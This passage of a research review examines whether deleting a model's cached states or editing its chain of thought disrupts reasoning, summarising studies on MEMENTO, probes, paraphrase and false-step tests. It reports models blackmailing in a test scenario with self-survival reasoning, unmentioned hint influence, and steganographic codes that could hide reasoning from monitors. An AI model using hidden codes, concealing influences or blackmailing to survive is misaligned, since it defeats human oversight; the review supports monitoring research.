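1. The model writes a block of reasoning. In the researchers' dataset, the average block has about 1,150 tokens.
2. It writes a summary of about 194 tokens, called a memento, while it can still attend to the block.
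3. The software deletes the block's keys and values from the cache but keeps the summary's.
4. The model writes the next block. It can attend only to the problem, the summaries so far and the new block itself.

One example problem is about arithmetic sequences of integers that start at 4 and include both 24 and 34. In its summary after the first block, the model writes that the common difference must divide both 20 and 30 and lists the candidates 1, 2, 5 and 10. It works from that list in the later blocks.

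The researchers made the dataset from 228,000 reasoning texts written by another model, QwQ-32B, which they divided into blocks. A GPT-5 model wrote the summaries and a second one graded them. Only 28% of first drafts scored at least 8 out of 10, and the rest often left out a formula or value that a later block needed. After feedback, 92% scored at least 8. The models in the table below trained on about 31,000 of these texts, first with every block visible, to learn the format, and then with finished blocks hidden.

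The table gives accuracy on the 2026 AIME, an American mathematics competition. The second row controls for the effect of training on another model's reasoning.

| | Qwen3-8B | Phi-4-reasoning (14B) | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 66.8% | 71.7% | 75.2% |
| Trained on the same reasoning without summaries | 64.7% | 69.8% | 74.1% |
| MEMENTO | 57.3% | 67.6% | 72.6% |
| MEMENTO with reinforcement learning | 64.9% | not reported | not reported |

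The larger models lost only about two points compared with the control, although they could no longer attend to most of what they had written. The smallest model lost seven points, which reinforcement learning recovered.

### The restart test

When Kontonis and colleagues planned the project, the easiest option was to restart the model after every summary, giving it only the problem and the summaries as fresh text. They explain in a blog post that they worried this would lose whatever the summary's states had absorbed from the block. They tested this on the finished Qwen3-8B model. In the normal condition, the software kept each summary's states. In the restart condition, the model still wrote the summary with the block in view, but the software then discarded the cache and recomputed it from the problem and the summaries alone, leaving the summaries' wording unchanged.

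On the 2024 AIME, accuracy was 66.1% with the original states and 50.8% with recomputed ones. The researchers conclude that the states carry "significant information from the masked blocks" that the summaries' words do not.

A summary's cached states are large enough to hold information that its text leaves out. At 17 bits per token, a 194-token summary holds about 400 bytes as text, while its cached states in Qwen3-8B take up 28 megabytes.

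The 15.3-point gap is probably not due to chance. The test used 30 problems, with 64 attempts at each in the normal condition and 8 in the restart condition. For accuracies in this range, the paper reports standard errors of 1.1 points for 64 attempts and 3.2 points for 8, so the gap is about 4.5 combined standard errors. But the test covered only one competition and one small model, so it is a poor guide to the size of the effect elsewhere.

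The harm from each recomputation may also be small. The two conditions have the same summary text only at the moment of recomputation. The model then writes its next block from different states, so the solutions diverge. The mathematical texts in the dataset had a median of nine blocks. If a solution has nine summaries, each recomputation would need to make only about 3% of the remaining successful attempts fail to lower the success rate from 66% to 51%.

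More seriously, the model had never trained with recomputed states. Throughout the second stage of training, it computed every summary's states with the block in view, so it learned to use states of that kind when processing later tokens. The recomputed states were unfamiliar, which might have reduced accuracy even if no useful information had been lost. Training a second copy of the model with restarts from the beginning would show how much of the 15-point drop remains.

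Even if lost information caused the whole drop, that information was not necessarily unwritten reasoning. A summary's internal states could hold a formula that the block stated in full but the summary left out.

### The passcode probe

Kontonis and colleagues tested what a summary's states contain by inserting a random five-digit passcode into one block of an existing solution. The passcode was unrelated to the problem, and no summary mentioned it. They ran the text through the model with finished blocks hidden, then trained a small neural network, called a probe, to predict each digit from the keys and values at a summary's tokens. No passcode appeared in both the training and test data. Guessing would get 10% of the digits right.

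| Summary | Access to the passcode | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The one before the block | None, because it came first | 10% | 10% |
| The block's own | Direct | 65.2% | 71.2% |
| The next one | Only through the previous summary's states | 26.7% | 23.0% |

The first row is the control, which shows that the probe can't find digits that aren't there. The other two rows show that information from a block enters the states of its own summary and that a little of it reaches the states of the next summary. If the probe's errors on different digits are independent, an accuracy of 26.7% per digit means it gets a whole code right about once in 700 attempts.

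The signal is stronger in later layers. In the next summary, the probe got 10.8% of the digits right at the fourth layer of Qwen3-8B and 26.5% at the last. For Qwen3-32B, the figures were 12.8% and 22.4%. One would expect this from the architecture, because the code has to move from the block to the first summary and then to the second. Each move takes a layer, so there is little opportunity for both moves by the fourth.

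The digits show that the states store information from the block but not that the model uses it, and nothing in the problem depended on the passcode. The leak comes with the architecture, and a four-layer toy transformer improved without leaking more. Its accuracy on its own task rose from 77% to 95% during training, while the probe's accuracy on hidden digits stayed between 17% and 19%.

The blog post makes the leak sound stronger than the paper does. It describes information that remains detectable seven blocks away and "scales with model capacity", but the seven-block result comes from the toy model. Of the two full-sized models, the larger one stored more of the code in the summary written with the code in context, but passed less of it to the next summary.

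### Models trained to continue from text alone

InftyThink and The Markovian Thinker split the reasoning into chunks and train the model to continue from a short piece of text carried over from the previous chunk, with freshly computed states. The Microsoft team decided against recomputing the states in this way. Kontonis and colleagues write that the information in the cached states explains why MEMENTO outperforms such methods. Their restart test doesn't establish this, because the model they restarted had not learned to continue from recomputed states.

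Penaloza, Malenfant and colleagues made a fairer comparison in *KV-streams for Efficient Compaction in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) by testing each agent under the conditions in which it had trained. They trained small agents, which work through a task by issuing commands and reading the results, and deleted older turns whenever the history grew too long. After each deletion, some agents kept the old states of the remaining text, and others had them recomputed.

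On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bugs in real software, the agents scored as follows:

| What the agent kept | States of the kept text | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|---|
| The whole history | Original | 51.5% ± 1.2 |
| A sliding window of recent turns | Original | 52.7% ± 2.1 |
| The most recent half, as in The Markovian Thinker | Recomputed | 53.4% ± 0.2 |

An agent trained to continue from text alone did as well as the others. The last two rows also differ in how much text is kept, so the comparison between them is imperfect. Each figure comes from a single training run, and the error ranges cover only repeated testing of the finished agent. But the comparison of both treatments of the internal states covered four deletion rules on two sets of text-based games, and under most rules the final scores were equal within error.

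This makes unfamiliarity a more likely explanation for at least part of MEMENTO's 15 points. Early in training, agents with a shortened history could do worse than agents with the full one, however the software treated the states, and further training could close the gap. The comparison isn't decisive for mathematics, because an agent can reopen a file it has lost track of, while a model halfway through a competition problem has to work out a lost result for itself.

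Agents that kept the original states reached the same performance on the games with 1.2 to 11.3 times less computing time, because the software did not have to reprocess the remaining text after every deletion.

Penaloza and colleagues also tested whether a model can use the information in its old states, which the passcode probe did not test. They assigned a model one of five fruits, had it count upwards for a fixed number of tokens, deleted the turn that named the fruit and asked which fruit it was. The model could not infer the fruit from the numbers, so it could answer reliably only by using the states at those tokens. After reinforcement learning, it was always right when the count was long enough, but unreliable when the count was only 16 or 32 tokens long.

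In a harder version, the assigned object was sometimes a television, but the final question listed only the fruits as options. The untrained model would almost never have answered "television", but the trained one learned to, and reached 100% as the count grew longer.

Training can make a model depend much more on its cached states. *AbridgeKV* (2026) compresses long reasoning into the cached states of learned pause tokens, which have no verbal content. With a quarter of the usual cache, its model scored 43.0 on the main test, compared with 43.8 with the full cache. Recomputing those states from the pause tokens alone would presumably lose nearly all the reasoning, since the tokens are the same whatever the problem. However, this example and the fruit example both involve information that was once in the text, so they are evidence about memory more than about unwritten steps.

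### The same comparison in ordinary models

Most models are not trained to work from internal states whose source is gone. *Positions Are Not Facts* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested three such models on 600 short histories in which a later statement updates an earlier one. In one history, Mike Mignola created the character Abe Sapien and works for Dark Horse Comics, and Andrew Stanton works for Pixar. An update then changes the creator to Andrew Stanton. One question is about the creator's employer under the current facts (Pixar), and a historical question is about the creator's employer in the earlier records (Dark Horse Comics).

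The researchers hid the original statement about the creator while the model answered. For the later text, they either kept the internal states the model had computed with that statement visible or recomputed them without it. All tokens stayed at their original positions.

| Model | Current question, kept → recomputed | Historical question, kept → recomputed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 86.3% → 93.7% | 74.0% → 32.7% |
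| Llama-3.2-3B | 66.3% → 69.7% | 80.2% → 60.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 84.2% → 95.7% | 82.3% → 44.8% |

Unfamiliarity can't explain this pattern, because recomputation improved answers about current facts in both Qwen models (Llama's gain was within the margin of error). The old states held information about the hidden statement, which helped with questions about the past but interfered with questions about the present. The models weren't just recalling facts from pretraining either, because the advantage of the old states also appeared on questions the models got wrong without the history.

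But the states held the content of a sentence about Mignola. Without that sentence, a human reader can't answer the historical question either. The information was lost with the sentence, and putting the sentence back would have been enough to restore it.

Li's experiments come closer to testing unwritten reasoning. In the order-cancellation test, the text gives the rule and the order's status but never states the decision. To separate the decision from the facts behind it, Li kept the status the same and changed one word of the rule to reverse the decision. Copying the states of the later text from one version into the other transferred the whole change in the decision, while copying the states of the changed word transferred almost none of it. Copying the states at eight well-chosen positions transferred about three-quarters of the effect, compared with at most 3.5% for eight random positions.

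So the models had worked out a conclusion while reading, stored it in the states of later tokens and relied on it when they answered.

This is good evidence for the first three premises of the disruption hypothesis: later tokens can read unwritten results, models store useful ones, and answers depend on them. It is also evidence against the last premise, that the model fails to rebuild what it needs. When Li recomputed everything after an edit, the model made the decision that the new text implied. Applying one rule to one fact is easy, and a conclusion that took more steps might be harder to rebuild, but Li's experiments include no case where recomputation lost a result that the text still implied.

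### A word the model did not choose

In a 2025 Anthropic experiment, described in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, researchers kept the text the same and changed only the model's internal states. They showed a Claude model a sentence and asked for the word that came to mind, but filled in its reply with a random word, such as "bread". When they asked whether the model had meant to say that word or whether it was an accident, the model usually said it was an accident.

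Next, they added a vector representing "bread" to the model's activations at tokens before the filled-in reply. The model now often accepted the word as its own and made up a reason for having thought of it. Adding the vector later, at the tokens of the follow-up question, did not have a similar effect. They tested 50 pairs of sentences and words. In Claude Opus 4.1, the effect was strongest slightly more than halfway through the layers, and it was larger in Opus 4 and 4.1 than in the other Claude models tested.

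The model's answer therefore depended on the states at earlier tokens as well as on the visible words. A transcript in which the model chose "bread" itself contains the same tokens as one in which somebody inserted it, so both produce the same states. Those states can only reflect how likely the model was to say "bread" at that point, and the injected vector altered that likelihood. They can't record who chose the word, so wiping the cache wouldn't erase a memory of what the model intended.

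Recomputing the cache from the unchanged transcript would give the model the same basis for its answer, but if a summary replaced the transcript, the model could no longer use the original context to infer whether it was likely to have made a particular choice.

A follow-up, *Latent Introspection* (ICML 2026), tested whether a model could detect a concept injected into its earlier context. The model's replies denied that anything had happened, but the logit lens showed signs of detection that faded in the last layers. Giving the model accurate information about how such introspection might work raised detection from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. A model can therefore have information about earlier states that it doesn't report, and a small change to the prompt can determine whether that information has any visible effect. This is a reason to try more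 than one wording of the final question when testing the effects of an edit.

### Rolling windows

Some chat software uses a rolling window, dropping the oldest messages as new ones arrive. In the April 2026 discussion on X, one user informally tested this on Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters. In one set of tests, the user removed up to 20 tokens from the start of an 87-token prompt and compared the states of the remaining text before and after. Another set used ten conversations cut to about 2,000 tokens.

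The values changed little, and the keys also changed little after the user corrected for position. Text generated from the reused states began well but soon started repeating itself.

The user wrote that keeping the old keys and recomputing only the values also produced "quite degenerate" output that started looping. According to a summary published with an archive of the thread, however, the output stays coherent and the method still saves most of the computation. That saving is doubtful too, because computing the values at a high layer requires running the layers below it.

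Little can be concluded from the loops. Zhou and colleagues did nearly the same thing in three models. They deleted the entries of a hidden statement, moved the later states up and corrected their rotation. Accuracy on the historical questions changed by at most 1.2 points. One difference is that the user on X had removed the very beginning of the text. Many models attend heavily to the first few tokens regardless of their content, and can become unstable without them.

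Penaloza and colleagues ran into similar trouble when they deleted individual tokens, but not when they deleted whole turns. They suspect that deleting individual tokens had removed the markers between messages. If either explanation is right, the loops came from how the software cut the text and aren't evidence about whether the model had lost a train of thought. The user on X also corrected several errors along the way and didn't measure accuracy on any task.

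### Agents whose history becomes a summary

Coding assistants and other agents usually face this problem when their context is compacted in the middle of a task. After ordinary compaction, the agent resumes with only what is stated or implied in the summary. Results for agents trained with compaction suggest that losing the old states need not matter. Agents without such training may do worse, but the more obvious danger is that the summary leaves something out. More than two-thirds of the first-draft summaries in MEMENTO's dataset fell short of the required standard, even though a capable model wrote them with detailed instructions to keep every formula and value.

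The most useful precaution is therefore to improve the text by having a second model check the summary against the history and by recording the reasons for decisions as well as the decisions.

Keeping the old states takes less computation and may preserve details that the summary missed, but it can also preserve facts that are no longer true. In the experiments by Zhou and colleagues, the two Qwen models scored 7 to 12 points higher on questions about the present when their states had no trace of the old record. An agent that has changed a setting or renamed a file might likewise act on the old setting or filename.

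Keeping the old states also makes an agent harder to monitor. The agent may rely on information that appears nowhere in its current context, as the model did when it answered "television", so someone who reads only the summary would miss some of what the agent is using. A log of the deleted text would restore most of the missing information, but not the conclusions that the model drew from it without writing them down. Recomputing the states from the summary solves this problem because everything the agent carries forward must then come from text that a monitor can also read.

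## Rewording, reordering and falsifying the written reasoning

Most experiments on written reasoning change the words of a chain of thought and have the model compute new internal states from the edited text. If rewording the text without changing its meaning makes the answers worse, the old wording may have contributed something besides its meaning. It could have carried information in code, or the model could have computed an unwritten result from it that it didn't compute from the new wording. If an edit makes a step false and the answer is still right, the model must have got the right value from somewhere other than that step.

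### Paraphrases

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, ran an early version of this test on an Anthropic model with 175 billion parameters, using eight sets of multiple-choice questions. A language model reworded the beginning of each chain of thought, and the tested model then wrote the rest and answered. Accuracy stayed about the same, so the particular phrasing did not explain why writing out the reasoning helped. But these chains averaged only four sentences, and the model had not been specially trained in long reasoning, so there was little pressure for it to develop a code.

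Reinforcement learning could create such a reason, because it rewards right answers whether or not the reasoning behind them is in plain language. Anthropic's *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?* (2025) looked for a hidden code in the reasoning of an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. An older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, paraphrased 10,000 of that version's correct solutions to mathematics problems. One copy of the base model was then trained on the original solutions and another on the paraphrases. If the original model had stored information in, for example, its choice between bulleted and numbered lists, the copy trained on paraphrases should have done worse. The two copies scored almost the same on MATH, a set of competition problems.

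The study's author gives a rough bound in the comments. If paraphrasing destroyed at least a fifth of any code, the code contributed at most five times the accuracy gap between the two copies. That is about 7 percentage points, which implies a gap of about 1.4. Written reasoning as a whole raised accuracy by more than 50 points, so even at the upper limit a code would explain only a small part of the benefit. The one-fifth figure is a guess, though, and with 1,500 answers per model, chance could produce a gap of 1.4 points. A commenter objected that if the paraphraser consistently turned numbered lists into bulleted ones, it would preserve the code in a new form. The author replied that the paraphraser standardised much of the text and varied some of the rest at random.

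The paraphrases sometimes changed the meaning. In one published example, the model correctly worked out that the cosecant of 330° is −2 and then wrote that it would double-check, but the paraphrase replaced that remark with "This is wrong". The trained copy still did about as well, which suggests that such remarks are not essential to solving the problems.

This experiment is better evidence about codes than about disruption, because the copy trained on paraphrases writes its whole solution without anyone changing the text partway through. A direct test of the disruption hypothesis would reword each paragraph while the model is still reasoning. The study tried this only informally. In the control, asking the model to put its thoughts into tagged blocks, with no rewording, lowered accuracy by 7%, so a drop after rewording would be weak evidence of disruption unless it were clearly larger.

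In another variant, the experimenter deleted words at random from the solutions before training a smaller base model on them. Deleting 5% of the words lowered accuracy slightly and deleting 20% lowered it a lot, with no significant difference between original and paraphrased solutions. Accuracy probably fell because a model has trouble learning from badly damaged text. If the deletions had damaged a code in the original wording, accuracy should have fallen more for the original solutions.

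These tests can detect a code. In *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision* (Skaf, McCarthy and colleagues, 2025), accuracy fell almost to chance when the researchers overwrote a code they had deliberately induced through training. Latent results are harder to rule out, because if paraphrasing doesn't lower accuracy, the model may have had no useful unwritten results, or it may have recomputed its unwritten results from the new words.

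### Shuffled lines and masked words

Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains*, made much rougher changes. They collected finished chains of thought from three open models, altered them and gave each model its own chains back. After each chain they added a phrase such as "Thus, the answer is" to make the model answer at once, because a model that was free to keep writing could solve the problem afresh. With no chain at all, DeepSeek V3.1 got 46% of the mathematics problems right when it could write freely and none when it had to answer immediately.

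The table shows accuracy with the original chain, with its lines in random order, and with all its words in random order.

| Test | OLMo 3.1 (32B) | GPT-OSS (120B) | DeepSeek V3.1 (671B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 78.0 → 78.0 → 77.7% | 91.3 → 90.9 → 62.2% | 88.7 → 89.7 → 89.7% |
| Graduate-level science | 58.1 → 55.6 → 48.0% | 71.2 → 71.2 → 55.6% | 78.8 → 78.8 → 69.7% |
| Programming | 55.9 → 46.3 → 0.3% | 50.3 → 43.4 → 31.1% | 63.5 → 61.0 → 27.2% |

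Shuffling the lines lowered scores by less than half a point in mathematics but by 2.5 to 9.6 points in programming, although Chen and colleagues write that the loss was under half a point across all models and subjects. The larger loss in programming is not surprising, because a chain of thought about a programming problem often contains drafts of the program, whose lines have to be in order.

Reading off the answer is easy when a finished solution states it. The researchers therefore also masked parts of the text, using GPT-OSS and the mathematics problems.

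| What they masked | Lines in order | Lines shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 91.3% | 90.9% |
| All letters | 96.0% | 90.6% |
| The answer, wherever it appears | 73.3% | 71.3% |
| All letters and the answer | 68.1% | 51.8% |
| All digits | 0% | 0% |

In one problem, the model must find the sum of all number bases above 9 in which the numeral 17 divides the numeral 97. In its written reasoning, it finds two such bases, 21 and 49, and adds them to get 70. With every 70 masked, the model can still see "21 + 49", so the addition is the only step it has to do without writing it down. The model could often do such steps, which explains why masking the answer lowered its score by only 18 points.

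With the answer masked, the words and the order of the lines can partly replace each other. Masking the letters lowered accuracy by another 5 points and shuffling the lines lowered it by 2, but doing both lowered it by over 21. Removing the question as well brought accuracy down to 3.6%. The model seems to use whatever is left to work out which numbers belong together.

The models also resisted false answers. GPT-OSS still scored 91.3% when the sentence "Thus answer: 123." was added three times as often as the true answer appeared, and 86.3% when the lines were also shuffled. In Liu's retrieval tests, described earlier, rival numbers hurt performance a lot, perhaps because nothing in those texts supported one number over the other. Here the model had a derivation that led to 70 and none that led to 123.

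Shuffling the lines of the written reasoning is a severe test of one version of the disruption hypothesis. A line that used to follow a derivation may now come before it, so the hidden states recomputed at that line can't contain anything the model had worked out from the derivation. Shuffling made almost no difference to the answers in mathematics. But the chains were complete before shuffling and usually stated the answer, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model could continue a half-finished solution whose lines had been shuffled. That case is closer to what happens when software edits the context in the middle of a task.

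### False steps

Lanham and colleagues also changed the meaning of the written reasoning. In one test they cut the chain of thought short and made the model answer. In another they had a language model introduce a mistake into one sentence, and the tested model continued from there. In one question, 30% of a population own a television, 24% of those own at least four, and the model had to work out what percentage of the population own at least four. When the mistake changed 24% to 20%, the model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67% instead of the right answer, 7.2%.

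The influence of the written reasoning on answers varied widely. Cutting it short changed over 60% of answers to algebra problems but under 10% on three sets of fairly easy science questions. This influence did not depend on whether the reasoning improved accuracy. On a test of logical reasoning, writing it out raised accuracy by just one point, yet only the algebra answers depended more on the text.

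Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, examined more closely what determines whether an error spreads. They took problems that a model had solved correctly in at least three written steps and did the following:

1. Alter one step, a quarter, half or three-quarters of the way through. In arithmetic, they changed a number or an operation. In other subjects, they inserted a false claim, for example that a wrong option was clearly right.
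2. Delete everything after the altered step.
3. Let the model continue from there and check whether its answer is still right.

The table shows how often the altered step led to a wrong answer, with the model's ordinary accuracy on the test in brackets. BIG-Bench Hard is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

| Model | Grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) | General knowledge (MMLU) | BIG-Bench Hard |
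|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 3.9% (86.5%) | 22.3% (74.8%) | 40.9% (57.9%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.4% (55.3%) | 62.8% (40.8%) | 65.5% (40.1%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B | 5.1% (38.5%) | 2.7% (52.4%) | 16.8% (20.2%) |

Jia and Mu conclude that models depend on their written reasoning for tasks they find hard but not for tasks they find easy. Their best evidence comes from comparisons within a single kind of task. Across 29 MMLU subjects, all in a four-option format, errors in the reasoning spread in 7.5% of cases in high-school psychology and 53.7% in the hardest subject. Changing a number in the reasoning led Gemma to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on grade-school problems and 64.5% on longer arithmetic problems from BIG-Bench Hard. Adding one to a number caused wrong answers about as often as more than doubling it.

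Difficulty doesn't explain everything in the table. Llama is about as accurate on grade-school mathematics as Gemma is on BIG-Bench Hard, but errors spread in 12% of Llama's cases and 41% of Gemma's. The DeepSeek model is the least accurate on two of the three tests, yet it has the lowest spread on the two harder tests, probably because training in long reasoning taught it to check its work. Of the variation their statistical model explains, Jia and Mu attribute 98.8% to difficulty and only 0.8% to the type of edit. But their four levels of difficulty are four groups of tasks, so any other difference between the groups counts as difficulty too.

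The figure for BIG-Bench Hard is probably too high, because the software sometimes marked right answers as wrong. In a random sample, two human readers found that 24% of the errors had spread, compared with 44% according to the automatic labels. They found 15% for MMLU and none for grade-school mathematics, so the three benchmarks stay in the same order.

### Silent recovery and open repair

A model can recover from a false step openly, by correcting it in writing, or silently, by continuing with the right value. It is hard to say how common each is. Jia and Mu had a language model classify recoveries as open or silent under four versions of its instructions, and the silent share ranged from 4% to 89%. Human readers agreed most with the version that gave 89%, which counted a recovery as open only if the text explicitly corrected the error. Most of the recoveries therefore seem to have been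 silent. On grade-school problems, Gemma corrected the error openly in only 1.6% of cases, even by the more generous count in the main results.

These problems were easy enough that the model could probably do the spoiled step without writing it out. This fits the argument by Emmons and colleagues that a model must write down its reasoning only when its layers can't do the computation alone. It also poses a problem for monitoring the text, because an error may have no effect on the answer to an easy task, and on a hard task the model may act on the error before a monitor can respond.

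### Is there a point after which steps stop mattering?

In Jia and Mu's experiment, early errors were more harmful than late ones. Errors spread in 33.5% of cases when they came a quarter of the way through the reasoning, 27.4% at the midpoint and 22.5% at three-quarters. Part of this decline occurs because later errors have fewer remaining steps to affect.

Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, argue for a sharper boundary, which they call the reasoning horizon. They place it 70 to 85% of the way through the chain and say that steps beyond it have little effect or even do harm. They falsified one step, deleted everything after it and made the model answer at once. They then measured its margin, the logit of the right answer minus that of the best wrong one, on a standardised scale. With $m$ for the margin, the score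 of a step is

$$\text{NLDD} = 100 \times \frac{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{corrupt}}}{|m_{\text{clean}}|},$$

where the clean margin comes from the complete, correct chain. If the margin falls from 4 to 1, the score is 75. If it rises from 4 to 6, the score is −50. The horizon is the step with the highest average score, leaving out the first.

| Task and number of steps | Llama 3.1 8B | DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | Gemma 2 9B |
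|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics, 8 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Matching brackets, 12 | 11 | 11 | 9 |
| Logic with invented categories, 16 | 16 | 16 | 11 |

These results don't support a general boundary at 70 to 85%. On the logic task, two of the three models have their horizon at the last step, so no steps come after it. The other values range from 63 to 92%. The definition also guarantees that a horizon exists, because some step must have the highest score and every later step will score lower.

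The scores are also hard to interpret. The corrupted chain is false and incomplete, so a high score may partly reflect the missing steps. Ye and colleagues point out that a low score may mean that the steps before the false one were already sufficient. The same doubts apply to their most striking result. Gemma got 99% of the logic questions right but became more confident in the right answer when its reasoning was false, with an average score of −52.5. They infer that the written steps distract Gemma from an answer it has already computed. Gemma may not need the steps, but the false chains were also shorter, so the experiment can't show whether the full reasoning lowered Gemma's confidence by distracting it or merely by being too long.

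The two studies also differ in what the model could do after the false step. Jia and Mu let it keep writing, so an early error could affect later steps. Ye and colleagues made it answer immediately, which gives more influence to whatever came just before the answer. A claim that a step does or doesn't matter therefore applies only to the way the model continued in that experiment.

### Backup routes

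In *Schrödinger's CoT*, a master's project at Brown University, Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) found evidence that a model may need a reasoning step even if it still gives the right answer when that step is false. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model, sums of two three-digit numbers and used 256 chains of thought in a fixed format. For 111 + 435, the chain adds 400 to get 511, then 30 to get 541, then 5 to get 546.

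Kang and colleagues changed "511 + 30" to "611 + 30" in the model's written reasoning and looked at what it wrote next. If the model used the altered number, it should have written 641. Averaged over the steps they tested, the model followed such edits 39.3% of the time. Even when it only had to copy the final total, it copied an altered total about half the time and otherwise gave the original. They take this to mean that the model had already determined its answer in at least half of the cases. But the model may instead have added the last two numbers again, since they were still in the text.

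They then let the model write freely after an edit and sorted 60 of the results by hand:

- In 73.3%, the model noticed the error and corrected it ("Wait, 112 + 100 = 212").
- In 13.3%, it kept the error in its working but gave the right total without explaining why.
- In 10.0%, it invented a step that made the error harmless. When the edit had turned "252 + 100" into "252 + 500", for example, the model continued with "− 325" and reached the right total, 427.
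- In 3.3%, it carried the error through to a wrong total.

The model could hardly have produced the invented "− 325" unless it had already computed the total, or something equivalent, before writing it. This doesn't show that it would have done so if nobody had changed the text.

To find out what happens without an edit, the researchers recorded the model's attention patterns (how much each position attends to every other) from 20 runs on different sums with no errors. They then gave the model a chain with an altered number and forced it to use the recorded patterns.

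| Attention while processing the altered step | Model followed the altered number |
|---|---|
| Free to respond to the edit | 21.1% |
| Copied from runs that also contained an edit | 14.7% |
| Copied from runs without an edit | 73.3% |

With normal attention, the model mostly relied on the number in the text, but when that number was wrong, it drew on something else. The middle row is the control and shows that copying attention from another problem does not by itself make the model follow the text.

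Activation patching gave similar results. The model usually followed the altered number when the researchers put it into the model's states at a middle layer (5 to 19), but mostly gave the original result when they put it in below layer 5. Kang and colleagues suggest that the early layers test whether the step makes sense, and that a change made after those layers isn't tested. Changes above layer 19 also had little effect, presumably because later positions had already received the original number.

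A backup that plays little part in ordinary runs can therefore preserve the answer after an edit. When this happens, tests with false steps underestimate how much a model normally relies on its text. This probably affects some of the silent recoveries that Jia and Mu observed. But the attention experiment covered only one step of an easy task, and most other steps showed the pattern less clearly. Backups also make the disruption hypothesis less plausible for tasks like this one, because a model that can work around a false number can probably work around a lost one.

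### Letting the model write the replacement

Resampling avoids putting an implausible sentence into the model's reasoning. The experimenter cuts the chain of thought just before a sentence and lets the model continue from there many times. Some continuations will happen to repeat the sentence in other words, and others will say something different. If the answers after the different ones are distributed much as before, the sentence had little influence. With $S_i$ for the sentence, $T_i$ for what the model writes in its place and $A$ for the answer, its importance is

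$$\text{importance}(S_i) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\;\big\|\;p(A \mid S_i)\,\big],$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far one distribution is from another. For a yes-or-no decision, a shift from 50% to 53% gives about 0.002.

Resampling a sentence is a fairer test than editing it by hand, because the model is more likely to override a handwritten sentence, which can be implausible in context. Macar and colleagues compared the two methods in a scenario where models sometimes resort to blackmail, inserting sentences meant to discourage it, such as expressions of doubt. Handwritten sentences had no visible effect on the surrounding reasoning in 24.5% of cases, compared with 11.4% for resampled sentences, some of which eliminated blackmail altogether. Sentences taken from the same model's other chains of thought had no visible effect in 27.6% of cases, so a sentence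 has to fit its context as well as match the model's style.

Resampling a sentence once is often not enough to remove its idea, because the model may express it again a few lines later. A simple measure that ignores this made all kinds of sentence in the blackmail scenario look about equally important. Macar and colleagues then counted only continuations in which the idea never came back. Sentences about the model's own survival took only one to four attempts to remove and had almost no effect on the decision (0.001 to 0.003). Sentences that set out a plan were harder to remove and had a larger effect. Someone reading the chain of thought might well have taken the survival sentences to be the motive.

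*Thought Anchors* (2025) applied resampling to two small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. By this measure, sentences that made a plan or dealt with uncertainty were more important than those that carried out a calculation or recalled a fact. Low importance under resampling can mean that a step is easy to replace rather than unnecessary. A model that skips a calculation can do it in the next sentence and get the same result, whereas a different plan can change the result.

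Macar and colleagues also used resampling to study influences that the text leaves out. They gave a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as a professor's opinion, and selected 40 chains of thought that ended in the hinted wrong answer without mentioning the hint. They then gave the model the same questions without the hint, followed by the start of the matching chain, which they lengthened one sentence at a time, and had the model continue 100 times from each point. The more of the chain they included, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, usually with no sudden jump at any one sentence.

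In this experiment the model computed all its states from a text that had never contained the hint, so the hint's influence must have come through the words, even though none of them mentioned it. The hint had changed what the model wrote, for example by making "Wait" 30% less common. An influence that the text doesn't mention can therefore survive complete recomputation, because it has already shaped the text. For the same reason, deleting a misleading remark from a conversation will not undo its effect on the remaining reasoning.

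Resampling can't test a sentence that the model would almost never replace with anything different, such as the result of an easy sum. It also changes the text and the model's internal states together, so it can't show whether a sentence matters because of its words or because of something the model computed while writing them.

### Whether models notice the edits

All these tests are harder to interpret if the model can tell that somebody changed its reasoning. Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* with four open models on science, mathematics and general questions. They altered half the chains of thought and asked the model whether its own had been changed, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

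The models' accuracy at detecting changes to reasoning chains was mostly only a little better than guessing, even though the prompt warned them about possible changes. It was no better without the warning. The models usually didn't notice when the second half of a chain was deleted on the science and general questions, or when the entire chain was replaced with one from another model. They did no better when they could report a change during their reasoning, and they judged changes to other models' chains about as well as changes to their own.

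In a further test, the researchers told the models how one step had been changed and asked them to identify it. The models found paraphrased or deleted steps with accuracy only in the low single digits. They found an inserted irrelevant step in 42.5 to 89.5% of cases, presumably because it was out of place. They did worse than guessing when the inserted step was on topic but didn't follow from the rest.

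If models can't tell a reworded chain from their own, suspicion of tampering is unlikely to explain a change in their answers. False steps differ from paraphrases because a model can respond to an error without suspecting an edit. GPT-OSS-20B corrected most of the altered sums as if it had made the mistakes itself. An earlier informal study, which Napa and colleagues summarise, found that models rarely remarked on edits, but did so more often when an edit contradicted their instructions or affected a decision.

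An edit may also have changed a model's computation even if the model doesn't report it. In the experiment by Kang and colleagues, attention moved away from a wrong number, a shift that doesn't appear in the text unless the model comments on the error. To find out whether an edit changed how the model works, experimenters have to take internal measurements, for example by comparing attention with and without the edit.

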